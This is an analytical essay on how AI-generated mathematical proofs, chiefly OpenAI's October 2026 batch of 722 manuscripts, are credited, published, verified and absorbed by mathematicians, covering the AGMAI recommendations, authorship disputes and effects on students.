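The angriest part of the dispute was about authorship. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says he never asked for Alpöge to be removed from Alpöge's own work, and that he was discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author. Bubeck thought it inappropriate for an employee of Anthropic, a competitor, to be an author of OpenAI's work. Buckmaster also says the offer, which he declined, was for a paper on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, so the two men may be describing the same proposal.

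He also took a remark by Bubeck about ruining his career as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for the wording and says he withdrew it immediately. No independent process has tested either account of the calls.

OpenAI recognises that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first and does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for its own result. Buckmaster credits the underlying idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

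Even if OpenAI used none of the pair's data, the episode gives mathematicians a reason to be secretive. Terence Tao warned that a mere rumour can now set off a huge AI effort before the original project is finished (quoted in Willison, 2026). He fears that mathematicians will respond by "no longer sharing any promising research directions".

### Who should be the author?

OpenAI names itself, not individual people, as the author of its AI-generated proofs. In its August announcement, it argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". This concern is reasonable because universities hire mathematicians partly on the strength of their papers, and a false byline would mislead them about what a candidate can do.

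Publishers mostly follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a blog post about the unit-distance proof, notes that OpenAI avoids this problem by naming the company as the author instead of the model. Its closest precedent is the Higgs boson paper, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line but lists nearly three thousand people at the end. The post recommends that OpenAI do the same if it publishes in a journal, and name at least one corresponding author to handle legal questions.

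Miller's experience in August supports that recommendation. He found no contact address for the ten results and had to look for other ways to reach OpenAI. The company could name a person to answer questions about sources without pretending that this person found the proof.

Henry Wilton objects more broadly in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that by refusing to name authors, OpenAI implies that mathematics "is no longer a human endeavour". Naming a contact person would not satisfy him, but falsely crediting people as authors would not make the work more human.

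The blog Computational Complexity argues that a released model becomes a tool, so a mathematician who solves a problem with it, even with a single prompt, should disclose its role but need not make OpenAI a co-author. On this view, the same proof from the same prompt would have OpenAI as its author before the model's release and the mathematician as its author afterwards. OpenAI's principle would not let the mathematician be listed as the author if the model had generated the whole argument. So the blog post treats a byline mainly as a statement of who is responsible, while OpenAI treats it as a statement of who did the thinking.

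The mathematicians whose papers helped train the model have a weaker claim to authorship. Researchers already cite the people whose work they rely on without making them co-authors, and according to the post, there is no reason to change this.

### Can a model rediscover an idea independently?

When two people find the same theorem, mathematicians call the discoveries independent if neither knew of the other's work. Letters, drafts and dates can support such a claim. A language model may have processed most of the published literature during training, so its developer can rarely make the same claim about a published idea. Miller is sure that his 2016 paper was in the training data, and he points to similar passages in the two texts. The model may have reproduced the paper's argument or worked the step out again from more basic facts, and the finished proof could look the same either way.

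OpenAI could investigate by training a model without the 2016 paper and everything that draws on it, then testing whether that model finds the same step, but this would be expensive. Checking logs would cost less. The Navier–Stokes agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and their logs would show which papers they opened, but not what the model had already learned in training.

The same question arises with private conversations, but there is no published source to check. In September Andreas Thom asked whether his ChatGPT sessions had contributed to the non-sofic result, and he considered OpenAI's answer misleading, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*. According to InternetUA's summary of a report in The Verge, he said the answer covered only direct access to his chats, not training. He was struck by how well the model knew methods that were not the most obvious or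 promising. His published theorem could explain much of that, so his suspicion is unproven. But he is right that removing a name from a chat leaves the mathematical idea in it, and only OpenAI has the records that could settle it.

The duty to cite published work does not depend on how the model obtained the idea, so OpenAI should cite Miller and Cohn. A person who rediscovers a known lemma cites the earlier paper after learning of it, and the earlier author keeps priority. Whether the model copied the idea or found it independently does matter for a charge of plagiarism.

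### What a literature search can catch

Searching the literature before release works best when the earlier paper uses the same terms, as Miller's did, and less well when another field uses different words for the same idea. A search can find complete solutions, as GPT-5 did in 2025, but it cannot find an argument that experts know but nobody has published. OpenAI could use a model to search for each main theorem and each supposedly new step, then ask a specialist about the closest matches.

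Roman Sauer recognised one of his own ideas that had moved between fields in this way. The idea is to replace a manifold, a smooth space of any dimension, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on the curvature of spaces, and Hannah Alpert extended that work. He told Proofs and Prompts that the idea and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative" and did not complain about credit.

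The proof of the quasi-Riemann theorem also combines older ideas. Leech and colleagues report that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers by their prime factors, but its stated contribution is making two existing comparison methods compatible. One commentator they quote saw "nothing much" original in it, though the number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full Riemann hypothesis.

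The October manuscripts have substantial bibliographies. In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counted 16,576 references to 9,399 human authors across the 722 manuscripts, or about 23 per manuscript. Ranking the authors by citations is a poor guide to their influence, because related manuscripts repeat the same sources. Osamu Fujino ranks first with 120 citations, but these come from only 12 result families, while Terence Tao's 103 come from 36.

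The totals also cannot show whether a manuscript credits the right paper at the step where it uses that paper's idea. Miller's August complaint was about one such step, and volunteers revising the October papers have found that some of the citations are incomplete. OpenAI promised better citations in future releases in its October announcement.

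## How should a large batch be published?

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but gave no details of the results. The same day, nine mathematicians launched AGMAI, whose first task was to advise the company on how to publish them. AGMAI issued its recommendations on 29 September, and OpenAI released the October batch a week later. The company partly followed most of the recommendations but did not follow the first, which was to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody outside the company can use.

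### Nine unpaid advisers

AGMAI lists its members as François Charles (École normale supérieure, Paris), Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study), Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge), Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial College London), Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley), Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford), Ravi Vakil (Stanford) and Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard). Gowers, Hairer and Witten hold Fields Medals, and Srivastava helps run First Proof.

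OpenAI had first approached some of them about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they set up an independent group instead and invited the others, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that OpenAI was responding to a protest statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by 22 September. The statement calls on the mathematical community and the AI companies to deal with the problems urgently.

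The members take no pay, and nobody else joins their discussions. The Institute for Advanced Study provides legal, technical and communications help. Hairer says the members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

He admits that nine people cannot represent a profession with such varied opinions, that AI companies can ignore the group's advice, and that he expects them to use it for publicity. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to publish properly could hardly complain about bad publishing. Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that a company with the slightest interest in academic standards could easily have hired mathematicians to help it meet them. Buzzi is right, but employees would have found it much harder to tell OpenAI publicly to stop, as AGMAI did a week later.

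AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views through an online form and received over 600 replies. It says a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations. This is weak evidence of what mathematicians in general want, because a plurality can be less than half and the respondents were self-selected.

### What AGMAI asked for

The recommendations begin with the request to stop. AGMAI warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field", in a passage Constantin quotes. The rest of the document advises companies that continue anyway.

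If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the usual route of a preprint, a journal submission and talks. For papers that nobody understands yet, it sets out five rules for the initial release:

1. The company searches the literature for related ideas and cites whoever introduced them, even if its model found them independently. It also has a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
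2. The papers go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. Each one gets a permanent identifier, and the repository records later changes. Ideally, readers can comment there too.
3. For each result, the company publishes the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
4. The company formalises the proofs as far as possible. The files include a challenge file for comparator and a machine-readable description of the formalisation. If formalising a proof would take too long, the company states clearly what Lean has and has not checked.
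5. The company explains how it came to use AI on each problem. For a large batch, it also publishes an overview of all the results, how it chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

AGMAI assigns the first job to the companies because AI models can already improve a draft substantially. If a model cannot reach the standard of a good human author, the company still has to do the best it can.

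### The October batch against the rules

The table compares the October release with the opening request and the five rules, some of which it splits into parts.

| Request | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing on proprietary models | Not met | OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems |
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Partly met | The manuscripts average about 23 references, but volunteers found incomplete citations |
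| Write conventional, readable papers | Partly met | The results appeared as papers, but volunteers found some hard to understand |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Not met | OpenAI put the papers in its own GitHub repository |
| Provide permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Partly met | OpenAI keeps earlier versions public and gives each paper a citation block, but controls the record itself |
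| Disclose prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Partly met | Prompts and reasoning summaries cover ten results, and OpenAI gave an average for computing |
| Formalise as far as possible | Partly met | About 252 of 719 manuscripts have Lean code that states the main theorem |
| State clearly what Lean has checked | Partly met | OpenAI warned about unformalised results, but the code for about 38 papers did not state the main theorem |
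| Publish an overview of all the results | Met | The catalogue covers all 372 families |
| Report failures on comparable problems | Partly met | OpenAI gave the total number of problems, which does not show how hard the unsolved ones were |

OpenAI released the batch only seven days after receiving the public advice. The short time is a reasonable excuse for unfinished formalisations, some of which need large amounts of mathematics that Mathlib lacks. It is a weaker excuse for missing citations and poor writing, because hundreds of AI agents can work on hundreds of papers at once. An average result took three hours of computing, so an extra hour per paper would have increased the computing for the published results by about a third.

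Labels stating exactly what Lean has checked would have taken even less work. OpenAI provided one for the Poincaré papers in December. Similar labels in October would have spared Kevin Buzzard and others the work of finding the mismatched theorems themselves.

Human editing seems to have been rare. Constantin reports that only two results departed from OpenAI's standard procedure. One was the zeta-function paper, which a person edited for readability. The other was a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, which are unusually symmetric.

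AGMAI also asked companies not to treat mathematical results as marketing for their models. The table omits this request because compliance depends on the company's motives, and the same announcement can both inform mathematicians and advertise a model. Retraction Watch quotes OpenAI describing the release as an effort "to push the frontier of human knowledge".

### Where could 722 papers go?

arXiv is the obvious independent repository for mathematics, but it now limits submissions to two papers a month. According to Times Higher Education (2026), some researchers welcomed the cap as a way to put quality before quantity, and others questioned its effect on science. At two a month, a single submitter would need just over 30 years to post 722 manuscripts. Posting one paper for each of the 372 families would still take more than 15 years.

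The cap protects arXiv's readers from too many papers, but it gives a company with a large batch a reason to use its own website. Few other repositories would suit the whole batch. Palomar accepts only Lean-verified results, so it could not take the unformalised manuscripts, which most need an independent record. Zenodo, a general research archive run by CERN, gives every version of a deposit a permanent identifier. Publishing there would meet most of AGMAI's second rule, but mathematicians do not usually look for new papers on Zenodo.

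Journals won't work for most of the batch either, because they need an author who can take responsibility for the paper and answer a referee's questions about the proof.

OpenAI's repository keeps a useful record of each manuscript's versions. It is on GitHub, which uses Git, a program that computes a fingerprint from the contents of each saved version. A mathematician can cite the fingerprint to identify exactly one version of a manuscript, even if OpenAI later changes the theorem. OpenAI also put a warning in the folder of each withdrawn manuscript. Readers who follow a link to the folder will see it, but someone who downloaded the PDF on 6 October will not.

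A GitHub repository is less permanent than arXiv because its owner can delete it or replace its history. arXiv does not let authors remove a paper after it has been announced, and earlier versions of a withdrawn paper normally stay available. There is no sign that OpenAI has tampered with its record, and anyone can keep a copy of the repository. But mathematicians still cite papers from the 1930s, so they need proofs to stay available for decades, and few would count on a company to maintain a website for 90 years.

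### Three results and their shepherds

OpenAI changed its approach for the three results it announced on 26 October. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups of researchers to understand the new work. OpenAI says the experts advised a different release strategy for each field. The three results were at different stages when the company announced them:

- In mathematics, OpenAI had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. The company waited for a complete Lean proof before it contacted experts.
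- In computer science, it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the time needed to solve 3SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science*, reported on 27 October that the manuscript and Lean files were public and that outsiders were still examining them.
- In physics, it announced a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, exists as a mathematically well-defined theory. Physicists were still reviewing this proof.

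AGMAI objected to the delay in one of these cases. In a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on 27 October, it expressed great respect for the scientists OpenAI had chosen but said that understanding should develop "in the open, with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean proof to be finished. That proof was now complete, so AGMAI saw "no scientific reason" to wait any longer.

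The quoted passage does not name the result, but it was probably the local smoothing proof, because the computer science files were already public and the physics proof was still under review. OpenAI did publish that proof with its Lean files. The request may have sped this up, or the company may have already planned it.

Waiting for Lean made sense in this case because it took one day and spared other mathematicians from studying a proof that might have failed. Giving selected experts more time with the finished proof is harder to defend. The first people to understand a new method can write the first papers that use it, so a private head start lets OpenAI influence whose careers benefit. AGMAI had warned against this in September, writing that human understanding should be led by the community and not directed by AI companies.

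Shepherds are still useful, because a proof that anyone can read may find no readers, especially in a small field. OpenAI could have kept this benefit without giving anyone a head start by publishing the files first and then asking experts to organise study groups open to all.

OpenAI's description of the manuscripts as "raw research data" is only partly convincing. An unread proof is a starting point for further work, as a telescope image is for astronomers. But a manuscript, unlike an image, contains a claim that a theorem is true, and if the proof fails, readers who relied on it have a problem that better interpretation cannot fix. The description also suggests that mathematicians should expect to clean up the papers themselves, whereas AGMAI wants OpenAI to do as much of that work as it can before release.

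### The case against any delay

Some mathematicians object to secrecy more than to poor presentation. AGMAI's first principle is that companies should publish significant results as soon as possible. There is a strong argument for going further and treating any avoidable delay as withholding knowledge.

From 21 September to 6 October, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 open problems but not which ones. A doctoral student could have spent those 15 days on a problem that was already solved. If one person were working half-time, or 80 hours a month, on each of the 372 problems, then during a month's delay they would together spend 29,760 hours on solved problems. Checking all 722 manuscripts at 40 hours each would take slightly less time, 28,880 hours.

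Not all of that work would be wasted, because a second proof can be valuable and failed attempts can lead elsewhere. Many of the problems probably had nobody working on them. But full expert review would take much longer than a month. If 100 specialists each gave four hours a week, they would need about 72 weeks to check the batch.

The usual objection to early publication is that it leaves the checking to readers. Clearly labelling unformalised manuscripts would remove much of that burden, because readers could choose to skip them. A researcher already working on one of the problems in the batch would still have to decide whether to trust the proof before continuing, but is better off with a doubtful proof to examine than with a rumour that one exists.

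### The case against publicity

A company can publish a paper quickly without promoting it. This would be compatible with the *Leiden Declaration*, which objects mainly to publicity that comes before checking.

The declaration grew out of a September 2025 workshop in the Netherlands. Sixteen mathematicians published it in June 2026 after consulting colleagues, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. More than 130 people had signed by the time it appeared. It accepts the use of AI in research but warns that mathematicians struggle to correct an error once a press release or blog post has spread it.

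Daniel Litt, who did not help write the declaration, told Gizmodo that the results AI start-ups rush to announce are "mostly correct and also not very interesting". He said this before the October batch, which contains clearly interesting results. But his point about incentives still applies, since a company gains from exaggerating a result's importance even when the proof is right. A batch makes exaggeration easier because reporters can quote the number of solved problems without understanding any of them.

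The declaration recommends that researchers disclose their use of AI, that journals review papers more strictly and that governments pay for public computing. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who worked on it, thinks disclosure may be the easiest to put into practice. Stricter review would catch more errors but take more time from referees, who are already scarce. Public computing would address AGMAI's complaint about a two-tier system, but only if universities also had models as capable as the companies' internal ones.

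*Open Letter about the Mathathon* makes the related argument that AI companies take the credit for new theorems and leave mathematicians to verify, explain and sometimes discredit the results without pay or acknowledgement. It criticises an event scheduled to begin at Caltech on 30 October, where participants were to try to solve open problems using $2 million in AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI.

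If each result costs between $1,100 and $11,000 including failed attempts, as the October figures suggest, the $2 million would pay for between 180 and 1,800 results. Participants would probably get fewer, because OpenAI's internal model was not publicly available. Checking even 180 papers at 40 hours each would take 7,200 hours, or more than four years of one person's work.

### The case for refusing to take part

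The Association for Human Mathematics rejects the whole practice, so better citations or a different repository would not satisfy it. In its statement of 7 October, it pointed out that AGMAI's advice began with a request to stop. It said OpenAI ignored this "central premise" while claiming legitimacy from its contact with AGMAI.

The association also argues that mathematicians have their own idea of progress, which depends on the history and needs of each field. An open problem can be useful because people develop new methods while trying to solve it. A company that solves 4,000 problems without asking the people who posed them ends this use, even if its proofs are correct. On this view, advice about how to release the results comes too late, because the harm occurs when the company decides to solve the problems.

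The argument is stronger for problems chosen to train students or test a developing theory than for questions whose answers people need. Researchers who want to know whether a fast algorithm exists, for example, lose little if an AI system finds the answer first. Mathematicians can also learn methods from problems that are already solved, as they have shown by finding many new proofs of old theorems.

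The boycott of OpenAI that the association urges would not have prevented the October batch, because the model needed little human help to produce it. A boycott would have more effect on the newer approach, in which OpenAI needs outside experts as shepherds, but it would also remove people who can press the company directly. AGMAI could not make OpenAI stop, but its rules gave everyone a public standard for judging the release.

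### What other companies do

AGMAI's advice is for any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. Unlike OpenAI's batch, Anthropic's best-known results have usually come out one at a time, with Levent Alpöge as a named mathematician whom others can question. This avoids much of the backlog that a bulk release creates.

A Lean proof does not guarantee a readable paper. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis did very well on AGMAI's fourth rule, because the whole argument was in Lean, but badly on the first, because it came without a readable paper. Early release was still the better choice for a result of that importance, since volunteers could confirm the theorem while work on explaining it continued.

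Naming a person involved in the work also gives other mathematicians someone to ask about it. With Harmonic's work on Erdős problem 124, they could ask Boris Alexeev which version of the question he had meant to solve. The October batch has 372 families and no named authors, so readers have to direct such questions to OpenAI.

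## What do mathematicians need to absorb the results?

Mathematicians have absorbed a proof when they can state its main idea, have removed its unnecessary parts, know how it fits with earlier results, and can teach it and use it in new work. Lean does none of this. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs in the October batch when OpenAI posted it.

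### One specialist's first evening

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, has worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. On the evening of 6 October she started reading OpenAI's proof and sent her reactions to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published them the next day.

She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It relied on earlier work without explaining how to get around known impossibility results, and many citations seemed irrelevant. She asked OpenAI's public model Astra what one central component guaranteed, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

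Proofs in this area usually encode each possible value of a variable as a long string of bits, chosen so that a test can detect a bad string by reading only a few of its bits. Specialists already had several such codes, including the long code and the short code. OpenAI's proof instead uses a new code, built by a recursive construction that Moshkovitz called "alien craziness". She still thinks there may be a proof with the half-space code, which she considers more natural.

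The result has a Lean formalisation, so she had good reason to believe the conjecture was true. She wanted to know why the strange code works and whether the proof needs it. If the half-space code is enough, specialists may get a proof they can teach. Otherwise, they could learn what the new code adds by finding out why the half-space code fails.

### Guides to the batch

Other readers began by sorting the papers. By 7 October, Lance Fortnow had written a guide to 103 of the 372 families, covering 188 papers on theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and related subjects. It briefly summarises each family, marks those with Lean files and links to the papers. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote another guide. Leech and colleagues published their digest for a wider audience on 10 October, with figures on how much OpenAI had solved and how much anyone had checked.

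Experts could write these guides in days because they mostly had to understand the statements of the theorems. Understanding the proofs takes longer. Henry Wilton told Proofs and Prompts that the list included more than a dozen problems he cared about, and that checking and digesting the proofs would take months.

Volunteers have begun some of that slower work by rewriting the manuscripts. Further research may follow, as it did with the unit-distance proof from May, which outside readers simplified and others soon built on. OpenAI later asked its "shepherds" to organise study groups for the three results it announced on 26 October, but not for this batch.

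### How two specialists reworked a proof by Claude

In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published a result that Claude had found and they had reworked. It concerns two standard problems in computer science:

- 3SUM asks whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps.
- All-pairs shortest paths asks for the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points. The textbook methods take about $n^3$ steps.

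Decades of research had lowered neither exponent, and many computer scientists hypothesized that nobody could. They connected other problems to these two with reductions, which turn a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another. They took it as evidence that a problem was hard if a fast method for it would also give one for 3SUM. The new paper refutes both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

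An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm, in a session with 16 million tokens of output and no human input. In September Anthropic sent the algorithm to the two specialists under a confidentiality agreement, offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude.

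The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers. The first has $N$ rows and $D$ columns, and the second has $D$ rows and $N$ columns, where $D$ is much smaller than $N$. Their product has $N^2$ entries, each a sum of $D$ terms. Suppose one needs only $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ of these entries. Calculating them separately takes about $N^2\sqrt{D}$ steps. Fast multiplication of the whole tables takes slightly more than $N^2$ steps, but most of them are spent on unneeded entries.

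Fast multiplication cuts the tables into blocks and applies a small algebraic identity to smaller and smaller blocks. The calculation branches like a tree, with single multiplications at the tips. Claude's algorithm skips every branch that contributes to no wanted entry. This saves work because, with an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, different entries share most of their tips. Each entry uses many tips, so without this sharing the wanted entries might together have needed nearly all of them. When $D$ is at most $N^{1/18}$, the algorithm needs only about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the full product. Existing reductions carry the saving over to 3SUM and shortest paths.

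Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept the core of the algorithm and changed much of what surrounded it:

- They replaced Claude's own reduction with published ones, which showed that specialists had already built most of the route to the result.
- They extended the algorithm so that it can answer requests for single entries without knowing in advance which ones people will ask for. This refuted three more conjectures in some cases.
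- They left out versions with slightly better exponents because these were much more complicated.
- They explained the algorithm without the specialised language of tensors, so that readers from other areas could follow it.

The two had earlier tried a similar approach with other identities and failed. That experience probably helped them see which features of Schönhage's identity matter. They could also explain why the method does not seem to work for some related problems, and they listed questions for others to work on. Anthropic had a model verify the main results in Lean only after the two had finished the paper.

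Readers therefore got a clear paper and two people who can answer questions about it. Giving each of the 372 October families the same treatment would take 744 assignments for specialists, who are scarce in some fields. The arrangement also gave the two specialists a private head start, which they used to prove further results that a competitor might otherwise have found. AGMAI criticised OpenAI's selective sharing in October for this kind of unequal access. Giving two specialists a few weeks with one result is easier to defend, because everyone else then received a much better paper.

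### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

For some purposes, knowing that a result is true is enough. A computer scientist who used the 3SUM hypothesis to argue that a problem is hard needs to know only that the hypothesis is false. But the faster algorithm that disproves it has little direct use. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 removes less than 2% of the steps, and the constants that this calculation ignores are enormous. The result is valuable mostly for what people can do with the technique.

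Knowing that the theorem is true doesn't tell mathematicians where the proof technique applies. Alman and Vassilevska Williams reduce both problems to finding triangles in a network with three groups of points, and their method needs one group to be far smaller than the other two. The case with three groups of similar size is still open, so they suggest a possible new hypothesis that this case is hard. Researchers could not have made that suggestion knowing only that the old hypotheses were false.

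Aaronson makes a similar argument about the October batch. He has no doubt that experts who understood the ideas in all 372 families would find new uses for them, some practical. He also points out that the alternative is to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

A recent search for elliptic curves shows how much computers can do with an idea that people already understand. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that people using AI have found thousands of curves of rank at least 30 or 31 since August, and three of rank at least 32. All of them come from a technique that Noam Elkies introduced in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and the researchers see no sign of an idea, from people or AI, that would settle the question.

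The example is weak evidence that new ideas have to come from people, because the new code in the Unique Games proof is a new idea and a model found it. If models become better than people at explaining and applying the results that models produce, the practical case for human understanding will weaken.

Some mathematicians would still object. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster saying at an MIT panel in November that "for math to be important, it has to have human understanding". Evidence that AI systems are reliable does not answer these objections, because they are about what mathematics is for.

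*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a political reason. A community that depends entirely on systems it cannot question, replace or govern has lost some of its freedom, even if the systems are extremely reliable. The argument draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used against them. Mathematicians already depend on theorems they have not checked, but they can question the colleagues who proved them or learn the subject themselves.

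*Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) asks whether it would be so bad if AI helped settle problems such as Goldbach's conjecture. It recommends that mathematicians take charge of the technology and use it to do the mathematics they love. Having many results may also make a new kind of understanding possible. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao suggests solving thousands of problems at once and studying the results statistically, so nobody would have to read every proof.

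Human understanding is also useful regardless of these values, because checking that a formal statement expresses the intended question takes knowledge of the subject. This is a good reason to keep experts in every field, but the check does not require people to understand every proof.

### Who should pay, and for what?

AGMAI holds the companies responsible. In its second step, after the initial release, a company should support the work of understanding any result that nobody yet understands, with more support for more important and complex results. AGMAI recommends that existing nonprofits with established procedures for awarding grants choose which efforts receive the money, rather than the companies or AGMAI itself.

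On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that funds mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the total combines funding and resources from the foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI pledged $5 million. OpenAI has also promised workshops. There appears to be no public account of how much of the money has been paid out.

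Involving an established foundation fits AGMAI's advice, as long as the companies do not influence the grants. The $15 million is modest for the size of the task. If a postdoctoral researcher costs $100,000 a year, it pays for 150 years of work, or about five months for each October family, assuming the whole sum is cash and none of it goes to other AI-generated results, such as Anthropic's.

Researchers also need a career incentive to do this work. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, uses Tao's distinction between "proof scarcity" and "proof abundance". Journals, prizes and doctoral programmes developed when correct proofs of hard theorems were rare, so they mainly reward finding proofs. When proofs are plentiful, explaining them becomes a larger part of the job. Liu counts people who understand and explain an AI-assisted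 proof as contributors to it, alongside those who built or used the tools.

The mathematicians who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October proposed detailed changes. Besides the expert-guided formal libraries mentioned earlier, their Harvard CMSA report asks the community to build curated, connected repositories of mathematics, with room for databases, interactive work and exposition. Its advice on credit and hiring includes these points:

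- Departments should give less weight to the first proof of a result, especially if AI tools can produce the argument with little work.
- They should give credit for clear exposition, good questions, formalisation and the upkeep of shared projects.
- They should still value a person's independent proof or partial progress when an AI result overlaps with it.
- Job applications could include explanatory videos, and departments might accept research statements without future plans for now.
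- A paper that uses a theorem should cite the source most helpful to readers.

The last proposal would encourage people to write good explanations, because someone who turned the Unique Games proof into a readable paper could receive many of the citations that would otherwise go to OpenAI's manuscript. The proposal would be less fair to a human author who made a discovery and explained it badly, so papers would do better to cite both the original and the explanation.

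Rewarding mathematicians for exposition may not protect their careers for long, because AI systems can write explanations too. Committees would then struggle to judge an author's understanding from an expository paper, as they already do from a proof.

### Students and early-career researchers

The October batch both impressed and unsettled many mathematicians. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of the quasi-Riemann theorem as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of group theory on the list and had expected this to happen about a year later. Roman Sauer, whose own idea appears in two of the solutions, concluded that mathematicians should "radically expand" their view of what they do. Nicholas Williams was sad that solving problems might no longer distinguish mathematicians from other people. But Moshkovitz was pleased to learn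 that she was right about the Unique Games Conjecture, which many of her colleagues had doubted.

Experts expect students to suffer most, particularly graduate students about to enter the profession, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* had already warned that AI's threats often disproportionately affect students and early-career mathematicians. A professor still has a job and a reputation after AI settles a favourite conjecture, but a doctoral student may have spent three years on a problem whose solution was supposed to secure a first job, and then find it on a list of 372 problems with AI-generated solutions.

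Henry Bradford fears that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend the years it takes to become good enough to contribute to mathematics. Akshay Venkatesh warned in Quanta Magazine that mathematicians who rely on AI could lose the direct experience of understanding something. That loss would probably harm students more, because they are still learning to tell when they have understood a proof.

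Aaronson has little patience with mathematicians who want companies to leave their problems alone. He thinks anyone may try to solve an open problem, that nobody could enforce a ban, and that those who want one have shown how it would help their careers but not how it would help the public. Bradford's worry suggests that a ban might help the public, since society will need people who understand mathematics and they need problems to train on. But that need is a reason to pay for training and change how departments hire, and it does not require leaving important questions unanswered.

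Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, proposed such a change the day before the release. They expect the "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records to end. Departments would judge candidates less by papers and more by talks, discussion, mentoring and collaboration, and graduate programmes would use more oral examinations. Questioning candidates in person would work better than counting expository papers, because understanding is hard to fake through an hour of questions. But it takes much more of the examiners' time, and it could favour confident speakers and students with well-connected advisers.

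Advice to students varies in how much AI it recommends. *Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026) urges them to keep learning mathematics in established ways, share ideas with other people and organise with fellow students. The Harvard group and Liu both want to protect mathematicians who choose not to use AI, but that protection will help them little if hiring committees continue to compare candidates by how many theorems they have proved. A separate Harvard meeting of 24 mathematicians in September produced recommendations for departments to discuss as they revise their doctoral programmes (Harvard CMSA, *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*, 2026).

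### Would access to the model help more?

With better access to AI models, other mathematicians could have made the October discoveries. Wu had tried many times to settle a famous question about Thompson's group F with ChatGPT, but it was OpenAI's internal model that answered it. Wu guessed that the earlier attempts failed because they lacked the newest model or enough tokens.

OpenAI has expanded access to its public models. In July, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced a free programme for 100,000 researchers. The first wave brought more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places, and the company decided to fill the first 10,000 places by lottery. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published on 16 November, raised the target to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants, each giving the recipient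 and up to two collaborators free use of ChatGPT Plus. By default, the company does not train on data from the programme, which may reassure mathematicians who followed the Navier–Stokes dispute.

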